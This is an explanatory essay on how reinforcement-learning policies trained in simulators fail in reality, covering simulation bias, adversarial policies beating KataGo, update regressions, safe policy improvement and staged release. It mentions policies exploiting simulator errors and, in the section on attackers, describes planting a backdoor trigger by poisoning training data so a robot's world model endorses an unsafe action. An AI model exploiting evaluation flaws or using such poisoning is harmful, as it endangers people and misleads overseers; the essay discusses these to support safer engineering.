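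Choosing the winner can still be worthwhile. If the candidates' real quality also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer of 20 will look about 13 points better than average but really be about 6.6 points better. The developer has probably picked a good candidate, but its score overstates how good it is.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study this effect for policies trained on randomized simulators. Let θ stand for the policy's weights. *J*(θ) is its average score over all the simulator settings that the developer considers possible, such as different masses and frictions. *Ĵ*(θ) is its average over the settings that the developer happened to sample. They define the simulation optimization bias as

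E[max *Ĵ*(θ)] − max *J*(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all possible weights. The bias can't be negative, because the highest sampled score is at least as high as the sampled score of the policy that is really best, and that policy's sampled score is correct on average. Sampling more settings reduces the bias.

In one illustration, a person in a catapult may be on Mars or Venus and wants to adjust the spring so that the average flight is as low as possible. If most of the trials happen to be on Venus, the person will choose a setting that suits Venus, and it will seem to work better in those trials than it does on average.

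Muratore and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop training. Their algorithm estimates how far a candidate policy falls short of the best policy for a sample of simulator settings, and stops training when the shortfall is small enough. The policies worked on two real balancing devices without any training on real data. However, the method treats the real world as one more draw from the same range of settings. The rule can detect a policy that has adapted too closely to the sampled settings, but not a mistake that all the settings share.

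Real trials can reveal such a mistake. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes a measure of how closely policies' scores in the simulator correlate with their scores in reality. A correlation near 1 means that the simulator predicts real performance well, while one near 0 suggests that the policies have exploited its errors. The review also cites a 2010 hypothesis that the best solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models poorly.

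Another remedy is to penalize uncertainty, by taking points away whenever the policy enters a situation that the simulator may have wrong. The lemma's proof suggests how many. If the simulated rewards *r* are correct and *u* is at least as large as the simulator's total probability error for a given state and action, the developer can train on

*r* − γ*u*/(2(1 − γ))

A policy's simulated value can then never exceed its real value. With γ at 0.99 and *u* at 0.01, this very cautious penalty is 0.495, about half the largest possible reward for a step, so a developer may prefer a smaller one.

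The developer also has to estimate *u*. A common method is to train several world models and measure how much their predictions differ, but models trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction. Another drawback of the penalty is that it teaches a policy to stay away from unfamiliar situations, so the policy gets little practice with rare events such as floods, which a robotaxi can't always avoid.

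### What the simulator leaves out

Training tries to maximize the policy's average score over simulated runs:

Σ *P*(*x*) *R*(*x*)

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of run *x* in the simulator and *R*(*x*) is its total reward. If *P*(*x*) is zero, the run contributes nothing, however terrible its outcome.

Suppose a truck ahead of a robotaxi loses a wheel on one trip in 100,000, and the resulting crash carries a penalty of 10 million points. The penalty averages 100 points per trip, so preventing the crash would be worth giving up as much as 99 points of progress on every trip. If simulated trucks never lose wheels, training won't reward the model for preventing the crash.

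Training may even remove protection the policy already had. A policy that first learned from human drivers might leave a long gap behind trucks. If the gap lowers the score by 2 points a trip and never prevents a simulated crash, further training will tend to shorten it. The developer would then see a higher score and no new simulated crashes.

A simulator can leave out quite ordinary details. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that controls a power grid without knowing how long its circuit breakers take to open and close. If the agent switches several breakers in quick succession, it could cause a short circuit, which could lead to a fire or a blackout. Simulated data also tend to be too clean, and Liu and David warn that adding artificial noise rarely reproduces the full complexity of real operation. Mao and colleagues mention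 that freezing rain is hard to simulate and predict, and that there is often too little historical data to model it.

Hicks and colleagues find many simplifications in the simulators used to train AI agents to defend computer networks. The attackers usually follow fixed strategies. The defending agent may receive only one bit for each computer, showing whether anyone has detected a break-in, while one workstation's disk can hold a terabyte. The simulation also proceeds in turns, whereas on a real network hundreds of programs run at once and messages can arrive late or out of order. An agent that relies on the simulator's quirks may do very well in training but behave unpredictably on a real network.

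Some researchers conclude from specialists' experience that a simulator's realism limits how well a network-defense agent can perform on real networks, however sophisticated the learning method. The conclusion doesn't rest on a measurement of how much performance such agents lose when they move from simulation to real networks. As a strict rule it seems too strong, since policies trained in fairly crude but heavily randomized simulators have worked on real robots. It is more convincing for omissions, because no learning method can discover an attack that the simulator doesn't contain.

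A developer can reduce omissions by asking people who have seen other failures. An engineer who has investigated slow erosion elsewhere could tell the dam company about it in one conversation. Asking works only for events that somebody has seen or imagined.

For the rest, a system could recognize that it is in an unfamiliar situation and stop. Liu and David describe a robot, trained on demonstrations in a simulated kitchen, with an error detector that prevents it from acting in unfamiliar states. This suits a kitchen robot, which can usually stand still without hurting anyone. It is harder to apply to a car in fast traffic, and it would probably fail at the dam, because slow seepage looks much like the effects of a wet month.

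### Tests that repeat the mistake

The dam company tests its classifier in the same simulator it used for training, and the classifier catches every simulated failure. Suppose that before the test, an outside engineer thought there was a 30% chance that the simulator models seepage incorrectly. The classifier would pass whether or not the simulator is right about seepage, so the engineer's estimate should stay at 30%.

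The same problem arises when a robot uses a world model during operation to check whether its next action is safe. Liu and colleagues call the result a predictive safety illusion. A confident but incorrect prediction makes an unsafe action look certified, and people or other software may rely on that action more than if it had not been checked. If the policy was also trained in the same world model, it is likely to choose actions that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

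The natural remedy is to test the model in a simulator that someone else built. If each simulator has a 10% chance of missing a particular fault, and the misses are independent, two simulators will both miss it 1% of the time, and three will all miss it 0.1% of the time.

In practice, the people who build simulators read the same textbooks and often use the same data. Suppose that half of the 10% comes from an assumption that every builder shares. The chance that two simulators both miss the fault is then about 5.3%, and adding more simulators can't bring it below 5%. The dam company would benefit more from one team that used different methods and data than from three more teams trained on the same textbooks.

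Disagreement between simulators may be more useful than agreement. If two simulators predict different outcomes for the same situation, at least one is wrong, and the engineers know what to measure next. If they agree, they could both be right or share the same mistake.

Hicks and colleagues recommend comparing a fast, simplified network simulator with real or emulated software, to check that the same actions are possible in both and have the same effects. Emulation runs the actual programs on virtual computers, so the developer doesn't have to guess how the programs behave, although someone still has to invent the attackers and ordinary users.

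### How large the gap can be

Zhou and colleagues used the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, to build a cheap physical test of the reality gap. They trained one agent in the usual simulation, where it receives perfect images and the game waits for each move. Another agent watched the screen through a camera, but the game still waited. A third agent played at normal speed, with the game running on a separate computer. It watched through a camera and used an electronic keyboard that held each key down for about 116 milliseconds, or seven frames of the game.

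They scored each agent by

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

so random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. The table gives the average of the middle half of 100 games.

| Where the agent trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.6 |
| Simulation | Camera, game waits | 0.006 |
| Simulation | Camera and keyboard, game runs on | 0.021 |
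| Camera, game waits | Same | 0.65 |
| Camera, game waits | Same, with the image shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 |
| Camera and keyboard, game runs on | Same | 0.49 |
| Camera and keyboard, game runs on | Same, with the image shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 |

The simulation-trained agent was more than eleven times as good as a person in the simulator but barely better than random play outside it. The camera alone ruined its performance, although the image was only somewhat darker, blurrier and more distorted, and a person could have played from it easily.

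The same 10 million training steps took 0.3 days in simulation and 19.1 days with the camera and keyboard. The physically trained agents played reasonably well, so the equipment doesn't explain the simulation-trained agent's failure. But shifting the image by five pixels ruined their play too. This suggests that much of the problem was narrow training, which can also happen outside simulation. The experiment covers only one game and one standard learning algorithm, and an agent trained on randomly altered images would probably have lost less performance.

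Other policies have transferred well. Zhou and colleagues describe a controller that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained in simulation to shape the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion device. On the real device, it managed complex tasks and responded effectively to new situations. The policies for OpenAI's robotic hand and the two balancing devices also transferred well. In all of these cases, engineers had a good physical model of a narrow task and could see at once if the policy failed. The cases are good evidence that a policy can learn ordinary operation from a simulator, but they provide little evidence about rare events, which hardly had time to occur.

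The published successes may also make transfer look more reliable than it is. Zhou and colleagues list studies of smart buildings, road traffic, trains and rivers in which the learned policy was never tested outside the simulator, so nobody knows how many of these policies would have transferred. In one, researchers used ten years of weather records to train a controller for a building's heating, lighting, blinds and windows, but never tried it in a real building.

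### Correcting the simulator with a few real measurements

Real tests are expensive, but a developer may need surprisingly few of them to correct a simulator's average. Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 emergency stops and get an average stopping distance of 30 meters. They repeat 20 of these stops on a test track, and calculate

corrected average = simulated average + average of (real − simulated)

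If the real car needs 1.5 meters more on average, the corrected figure is 31.5 meters.

The correction is precise when the simulator makes similar errors each time. If the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 meters, the standard error is 0.9/√20, or about 0.2 meters. If the engineers had used only the track, and stopping distances varied between situations with a standard deviation of 8 meters, the standard error would have been about 1.8 meters. They would have needed around 1,600 real stops to reduce it to 0.2 meters. But if the simulator's errors varied as much as the stopping distances, the simulation would not have improved the precision.

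Twenty stops on dry asphalt can't correct the simulator for ice, though. The correction is also based on how the tested policy drives. After retraining, the policy may drive in a way that exposes different simulator errors, so the engineers need to test it on the track again.

Developers can also use real data to correct simulated images. Liu and David describe a neural network that makes simulated images look like real ones while preserving the content that matters for the task. The network doesn't need a real counterpart for each simulated image. This method might have helped with the Breakout camera, but it can't add an event that the simulator left out.

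Small physical experiments are probably the most valuable measurements for rare events. The dam company could build a two-meter earth embankment in a laboratory and let water erode it. If seepage rose slowly in even one run, the engineers would know that their assumption of a steep rise doesn't always hold. A small embankment may not erode like a large dam, so they couldn't learn from the experiment how often seepage would rise slowly in a real dam or exactly what that would look like.

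### Go, where the simulator is exact

Go is a useful test case because its rules are complete, so a computer can simulate the game without error. If a policy trained in that simulation has a serious weakness, something other than simulator error must be the cause.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could send any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but had no access to the weights.

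The attacker learned to let KataGo form a large ring of stones, and then to capture the whole ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting. More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacker isn't a strong player, and amateurs can beat it.

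People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Ordinary play had apparently not revealed it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which such an attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo playing with only 32 visits. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against the new version, it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with later versions.

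| KataGo version | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defense | Original | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Retrained separately | 56% | 65,536 |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo was becoming safer. There is some sign of progress in how well the attacks hold up when KataGo searches more. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the researchers, the attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

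Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. An attacker exploiting it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

As a more thorough defense, they then spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, still won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series won 42% even at 65,536 visits. Most of these attacks were variations on capturing a ring, and a human player would find them all about equally easy to stop.

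The researchers also tested whether the design of KataGo's neural network was to blame by training a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would reveal its mistakes.

Every position in these attacks on KataGo was legal, and the simulator would have scored it correctly. KataGo had too little experience of such positions, and a more accurate simulator could not have provided it. Similarly, a driving simulator with perfect physics won't prepare a car for a jackknifing trailer if trailers almost never jackknife in its training runs. Self-play could still be said to have a reality gap, because it simulates the opponent and real opponents play differently. In that sense, Go has the same problem as a driving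 simulator with overly polite drivers.

This evidence is more worrying for systems that face attackers, because an attacker looks for the worst case and adapts after each update, whereas a natural hazard such as a flood does not. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against an attack that stays the same, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to correct a model's response to a known hazard. But no two floods are identical, and KataGo kept failing on variations that a person would hardly notice.

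### Attackers who look for the mismatch

An attacker may not need access to the system they want to defeat. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacking program's games. He won more than 90% of his games, without help from a computer, against a KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. If companies train their robots in the same public simulator, those robots could also share weaknesses.

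A delivery robot might learn in a simulator where every gray floor has the same friction. An attacker who can run that simulator could work out that the robot judges its speed from the color of the floor, and then spread clear oil on a gray one. The floor would look normal in the robot's camera images. Hicks and colleagues note that attackers on computer networks already tend to exploit the assumptions behind a system's design.

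Attackers can also create the mismatch. Liu and colleagues describe how a hidden trigger, or backdoor, might pass through a system that uses a world model. The attacker poisons the training data, for instance by pairing an ordinary-looking sign with an unsafe action. The association survives training and has no effect in tests that don't include the sign. When a robot encounters the sign, its world model predicts that the unsafe action will turn out well. If the developer then uses the robot's logs as normal training data, the next version may learn the association more strongly.

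Developers can search for weaknesses before release by training their own attackers. In the nine-round defense of KataGo, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. An attacker trained inside a simulator also can't find weaknesses that exist only outside it. The delivery robot's simulator has no clear oil, so someone has to test a real robot on real oil.

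Another option, which Tseng and colleagues suggest, is to keep updating the defending system while attackers are still learning to beat it. A developer who freezes the weights can't do this directly and would have to put the changing part of the defense outside the model, or release new versions faster than the attackers can adapt.

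## Checking, releasing and withdrawing a new version

An update can reduce the total number of errors and still cause new ones. Suppose the old version of a model gets 5.0% of cases wrong. The new version corrects half of these errors, or 2.5% of all cases, but fails on another 1.5% that the old version handled correctly. Its error rate is

5.0% − 2.5% + 1.5% = 4.0%

In a million uses, the update prevents 25,000 errors and causes 15,000. A developer who compares only the averages can't distinguish it from an update that prevents 10,000 errors and causes none. The new errors may also be concentrated in a small group of cases. If night driving makes up 5% of uses and all the new errors occur at night, the error rate at night rises by 30 percentage points.

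### Regressions and forgetting

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) defines forgetting as the share of negative flips minus the share of positive flips on earlier data. A model can therefore have many negative flips and still show no forgetting. In the paper's example, two updates produce the same amount of forgetting, but one causes negative flips in 1 case in 10 and the other in 3 in 10.

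Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in small language models that anyone can download. In five pairs of successive versions, the new version's average accuracy was between 4 and 20 points higher. On a programming test of 164 problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, at least 8% in every pair. One arithmetic question was about the income of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. The old model correctly answered $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which is what she would earn from one weekday and Saturday.

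Some of these flips may be due to chance, since the researchers took a single answer from each version. But the old versions' correct answers weren't all lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the new versions tended to get wrong the questions that the old ones had answered correctly with low confidence. This pattern was weaker in mathematics and programming.

New errors can do more damage than old ones because users haven't learned to expect them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together. Suppose a model makes errors on 5.0% of scans, and a radiologist knows its weaknesses well enough to catch 80% of those errors. She signs a wrong report for the remaining 1.0% of scans. An update then lowers the error rate to 4.0%, made up of 2.5% old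 errors and 1.5% new ones. If she still catches 80% of the old errors but none of the new ones, she signs a wrong report for 0.5% + 1.5% = 2.0% of scans, twice as many as before. She will probably learn the new weaknesses in time, but then the developer may release another version.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in any of three high-stakes domains, and proposed penalizing new errors during retraining. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other remedies. Distillation trains the new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs. An ensemble combines the answers of several models. A stricter approach is to set a maximum negative flip rate, which can be zero, and search for the best model within that limit.

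These remedies can make it harder for a model to learn anything new. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that have to learn additional categories. Adding a category reduces the margin by which the correct old category outscores the others, so even a confident answer can flip. Protecting the old margins prevents many flips, but the model may then learn the new categories poorly. The developer also needs examples of the behavior to protect, and may have none for rare events.

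Another option is to keep the old version running and send it the cases the new one will probably get wrong. In the example above, sending back a random 10% of cases would restore 0.15 points of accuracy and lose 0.25, so the developer needs a way to pick out the negative flips. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals, such as low confidence and a large difference between the two versions' predictions, and found that none worked best everywhere. They reported three trials in which they sent 10% of questions back to the old model, and only one produced a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 points, or about three of the test's 164 problems, and they chose the signal after seeing the results.

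### Separating a better model from an easier test

Developers often update the test data along with the model, because patients, roads or customers have changed. A higher score may then mean only that the new test is easier. Scientists at the FDA propose a way to separate the two effects. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, write *S*(model, data) for a model's score on a dataset and define

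learning = *S*(new model, new data) − *S*(old model, new data)

potential = *S*(old model, old data) − *S*(old model, new data)

Learning measures how much the update helps on the new data. Potential measures how much harder the new data are for the old model, and so how much an update may gain. Subtracting potential from learning cancels the old model's score on the new data and leaves the change that the developer would ordinarily report.

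In one example, a model's reported score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the whole increase comes from an easier test. If the old model scores 0.6 on the new data, the update improved the score by 0.2.

Their third measure, retention, is the new model's average score on all earlier datasets, with more weight on recent ones. Each step back in time multiplies a dataset's weight by *e*^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

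Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on an X-ray classifier. They simulated changes in the patient population by mixing real images from two collections and two kinds of X-ray equipment. Each dataset had 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing. The team updated the model four times and repeated each experiment 25 times.

When one population gradually replaced another, learning closely followed potential, and both performance and retention stayed fairly stable. In a second experiment, the researchers allowed only the last layer of the neural network to change. Retention remained stable, but performance gradually declined because learning never reached potential. In the third experiment, the population changed twice. The highest score came after the second update, when potential was at its lowest, so it probably reflected easy data more than a better model.

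The measures are easy to calculate if the developer keeps the old models and test sets, and they would show some problems that would be missed with a single score. But retention is also an average. After four updates, the original dataset has only about 10% of the weight, so a fall of 0.2 in the score on the original patients lowers retention by 0.02. A developer who still serves those patients should look at each dataset separately.

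None of this would help the dam company, whose datasets all come from the same simulator.

### Releasing only when the evidence is strong enough

Safe policy improvement uses a statistical rule to decide whether to release a new version. The developer estimates the candidate policy's value, which is the average total reward it would earn in use, and calculates a lower confidence bound on it. If the bound exceeds the old version's value, the developer releases the candidate. Otherwise, the developer keeps the old version. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this rule to automated driving.

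*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the general aim, which also allows for a small loss:

P(ρ(new) ≥ ρ(old) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the loss the developer will tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong. Suppose the old version is worth 80 points and a candidate's estimated value is 84. With little data, the candidate's lower bound might be 79, so the developer keeps the old version. With more data, the bound might rise to 82, and the developer can release the candidate.

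A policy's value is hard to estimate before anyone has used it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this by applying importance sampling to the old policy's logs. The weight of each logged decision is the new policy's probability of making it divided by the old policy's. The weight of a sequence of decisions is the product of their individual weights.

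Suppose a website shows advertisement A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, and 2% of visitors click on A and 5% on B. The candidate would show A to 10% and B to 90%. In the logs, each visit with A gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each visit with B a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The candidate's estimated click rate is

0.8 × 0.125 × 2% + 0.2 × 4.5 × 5% = 4.7%

compared with 2.6% for the old policy. The developer has learned this without showing the candidate to a single visitor.

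The complete procedure works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a minimum value, usually that of the old policy, and the acceptable error δ.
2. A fifth of the logs go into a training set and the rest into a test set.
3. The algorithm uses the training set to find one candidate that it predicts will pass.
4. It calculates the candidate's lower bound from the test set.
5. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

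The split matters because each test has a chance δ of passing a bad policy. If the developer tested two candidates on the same data and accepted whichever passed, the chance of accepting a bad one could be as high as 2δ.

In one experiment, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill had to learn to build up speed. With the most cautious bound, an improvement could be found after 900 recorded attempts. Other bounds needed far fewer attempts, but they rely on assumptions about the data that may be slightly false. Even so, tests using those bounds approved a worse policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, against an allowed 5%. Thomas and colleagues also used real data on how visitors to a large company's website responded to advertisements, though they measured the resulting policies in simulated runs.

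The guarantee applies to one update at a time. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) explains that the chance of accepting at least one bad version over *k* updates is at most *k*δ, where δ is the limit for a single update. With δ at 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing. A developer who wants a 5% limit across all 20 updates could set δ to 0.25% for each, but would need more data.

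### What the logs must contain

Importance sampling needs overlap between what the old policy did and what the new one would do. If the old policy never took some action, the logs have no evidence of its results, and the method counts them as the worst possible. This errs in the safe direction, because the developer will tend to reject a candidate that relies on untried actions. It also means the method can't approve a completely new response to an emergency.

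The longer the sequence of decisions, the less often the old and new policies overlap. If each policy chooses a definite action and the two agree 90% of the time, they agree on 100 decisions in a row only about once in 38,000 trips. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the data required grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Thomas and colleagues' method also assumes that the future resembles the past. If visitors' tastes or the traffic laws change, the guarantee is only approximate.

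A guarantee about average value doesn't necessarily guarantee safety, because a candidate's faster trips can outweigh an occasional crash in the average. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) therefore estimates the harm from unsafe behavior separately and compares an upper bound on it with a limit. This test uses data from the version already in use.

Even a separate test says little about disasters. Suppose a crash costs 10 million points and the developer has logs of 100,000 trips. A standard bound for averages, Hoeffding's inequality, has a margin of

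10,000,000 × √(ln(20) / 200,000) ≈ 39,000 points per trip

at 95% confidence, before importance weights make it any wider. If a normal trip is worth 100 points, no candidate could pass. Reducing the penalty would make the margin smaller, but then the average would hardly register a crash. There are sharper bounds, but the rule of three still limits what any of them can conclude from logs without a crash.

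### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues worry that many learning systems run on large numbers of devices that "cannot be patched quickly", so a bad update could do harm for a long time. Their method, baseline bootstrapping, lets the new policy depart from the old one only where the logs contain enough evidence. If a combination of situation and action appears in the logs fewer times than a set threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability of taking that action.

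Suppose the old policy chooses among four actions with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The logs contain plenty of examples of the first two actions but few of the others. The new policy must leave the 15% and 5% probabilities unchanged, but can give the remaining 80% to whichever of the two common actions has worked better.

Laroche and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares, where a policy has to reach the opposite corner but its moves sometimes go in a direction it didn't choose. They generated datasets and trained policies 100,000 times. Ordinary learning from logs improved on the old policy on average, but quite often produced a catastrophic one, because the algorithm relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data and had happened to go well. A competing method had an excellent average but some very bad runs. The researchers therefore also compared the worst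 1% of runs. In those, a variant of their method without a formal guarantee still did at least as well as the old policy.

The theory requires much higher counts than those used in practice. An earlier theorem that they cite implies that a developer could safely trust every combination in the data if each appeared often enough. For this grid, with a tolerated loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, I calculate that each combination would have to appear about eight million times. Baseline bootstrapping can give useful results without such coverage, and thresholds of around 10 to 20 mostly worked in the experiments. They are a sensible precaution, but the theorem doesn't explain why they are sufficient.

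The method's theory assumes that the old policy collected the data. When researchers collected it with a random policy instead, the method still beat its competitors, but it was not completely safe when both the threshold and the dataset were small. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers cases where the developer doesn't know the old policy and has to infer it from its decisions. Developers updating their own frozen model usually know the old policy.

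Keeping the old policy is also only as safe as that policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) emphasize in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that baseline bootstrapping assumes that the old policy is safe but does not guarantee it. At the dam, the method would preserve the alarm's inability to detect slow erosion.

### Why simulated data void the guarantee

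Both methods treat the data as samples of what really happens. If the data come from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

Suppose the old version scores 80 in simulation and the candidate 84, each to within 0.1 points. The simulator may overrate the candidate more than the old version, because the developer trained the candidate in this simulator and so gave it more opportunity to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator overrates the old version by 2 points and the candidate by 7, their real values are 78 and 77. The candidate would pass the release rule because its lead in simulation is far larger than the measurement error, but releasing it would lower real performance by 1 point.

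Simulation also disables baseline bootstrapping by inflating its counts. The method falls back on the old policy in situations where the number of examples is below a threshold. A simulator can produce a million examples of any situation, so every count exceeds the threshold and the method never falls back. A developer could count only real examples, which would restore the protection but also prevent the new policy from learning most of what the simulator was supposed to teach it.

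Laroche and colleagues had a different sequence in mind, in which a developer trains the old policy in a simulator, runs it in the real world, and then uses the logs to improve it. This is a good use of simulation for ordinary situations, but the logs will still contain few rare events.

Recent work has extended the theory without removing the need for real experience. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) notes that most existing guarantees cover learning from fixed data in problems small enough to list every situation. It proves a result for a policy that learns while interacting with its environment, using a learned world model. If each update stays close to the current policy, performance improves steadily, and the analysis relates the improvement to the world model's prediction errors. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the paper's algorithm matched or beat PPO, the algorithm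 Xiaomi used for its driving policy. But a developer can measure the world model's errors only against experience, and if that experience comes from another simulator, the theorem guarantees steady improvement only in that simulator.

### From silent running to full release

A developer can get real-world evidence about a candidate by releasing it in stages. In silent running, often called shadow mode, the candidate makes decisions from the same live inputs as the old version, but only the old version acts. The developer can check whether the candidate crashes the computer, responds too slowly, or makes different decisions from the old version.

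When the two versions decide a case differently, the candidate isn't necessarily wrong. With the error rates at the start of this section, they would differ on at least 4.0% of cases, and the candidate would be right in most of those. Reviewers therefore have to find the new errors among the improvements. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions share.

Silent running also shares the main weakness of log replay, which is that the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the candidate. This matters less for an X-ray classifier, because its answer doesn't change the X-ray. A new dam alarm could run silently for years at little cost, but the test would probably compare it with the current alarm only on ordinary days, when neither goes off.

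Next, the developer lets the candidate act for a small share of users or vehicles. This is the first time the real world reacts to the candidate's decisions, so it can reveal faults that recordings can't, such as behavior that confuses other drivers. The share should be a random sample of normal use, because results from only the newest cars in the sunniest city won't apply to the rest of the fleet.

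Random assignment can still mislead when users affect one another. If Lyft gave half its riders a new matching system, both halves would draw on the same drivers, so one group might gain only because the other lost. Lyft's switchback experiments avoid most of this problem by alternating between the two systems over time. Behdin and colleagues report that the company ran these experiments extensively before releasing the new system worldwide.

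The table shows the chance of at least one event during each stage for a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that drives three million miles a week and releases a new version every six months, assuming that events occur independently.

| Stage | Miles | Event once in 10,000 miles | Event once in a million miles | Event once in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the fleet, 2 weeks | 60,000 | 99.8% | 5.8% | 0.06% |
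| 10% of the fleet, 4 weeks | 1.2 million | Over 99.9% | 70% | 1.2% |
| Whole fleet, 20 weeks | 60 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 45% |

The small first stage is good at catching gross faults while few people are exposed to them, but much less reliable at catching moderate ones. If the new version doubles the rate of an event that used to happen once in 10,000 miles, the company would expect 12 events instead of 6 in the first two weeks. A test with a false alarm rate of about 5% would detect that change roughly two times in three.

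The rarest event in the table will probably not occur until the company has released the version to everyone, if it occurs at all. The dam company is in a worse position because it has only one dam and can't try the version on 1% of it first. A five-week trial would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including an event that happens once in 40 years. A developer could extend each stage, but a trial lasting years would delay repairs that everyone else needs.

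### Rollback

If the new version does badly, the developer can reinstall the old one. This works best when the developer has decided in advance what would trigger it, because people who have spent months on an update may find reasons to delay withdrawing it.

The longer a faulty version stays in use, the more harm it does. Suppose a fault causes one crash per 100,000 miles, and the company takes three days to notice the pattern, find its cause and restore the old version. A fleet that drives three million miles a week would have about 13 crashes in that time, while a trial on 1% of the fleet would have 0.13 on average. This is a strong argument for staged release, even though a small trial would take longer to reveal the fault.

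Rollback also brings back the old version's errors. In the example at the start of this section, it would remove new errors on 1.5% of cases and restore old ones on 2.5%. The developer may still prefer this if the new errors are more dangerous, so comparing averages is not enough to decide. The old version may also have become less suitable since its release, or may be unable to read a database or stored notes that the new version has changed. The developer should test rollback before it is needed.

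For a rare disaster, rollback usually comes too late. If a dam failed, the company would certainly withdraw the latest alarm, but reinstalling an older one wouldn't help anyone downstream. It might not help at other dams either, since the older version had the same blind spot.

### Limiting the damage from a bad update

Some protections can work even if the update is wrong. The simplest is to restrict the operating domain, the conditions in which the system may act. A robotaxi company might exclude highways, heavy snow or speeds above 25 miles per hour. A speed limit helps in almost any emergency, because halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, whatever software it runs. At the dam, keeping the reservoir lower would reduce the pressure on the embankment and leave more time to respond.

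Restricting a system's domain doesn't protect it when conditions change faster than it can leave. Fog may arrive mid-trip, or a car may not recognize that the road ahead has flooded. Some hazards occur inside any useful domain, such as a truck losing a wheel on a dry street. There will always be pressure to relax the restriction, because it costs money every day and its benefits are hard to see. A good record in the narrow domain doesn't show that the system is ready for a wider one.

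A simple fallback controller, such as Real-DRL's teacher, can take over when the main system is about to do something dangerous. Engineers can verify such a controller because it has few rules and a limited task, such as stopping a car, but the proof depends on the accuracy of their physics model. The controller may also take over too late for any action to be safe, and its default action can itself be dangerous, as when a car stops on a railroad crossing.

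Like a second simulator, a fallback is less useful if it shares a weakness with the first system. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 trips and the fallback fails 1% of the time it is needed. If these failures are independent, both systems fail once in a million trips. If 5% of the main system's failures come from a dirty camera that also disables the fallback, both fail about once in 170,000 trips.

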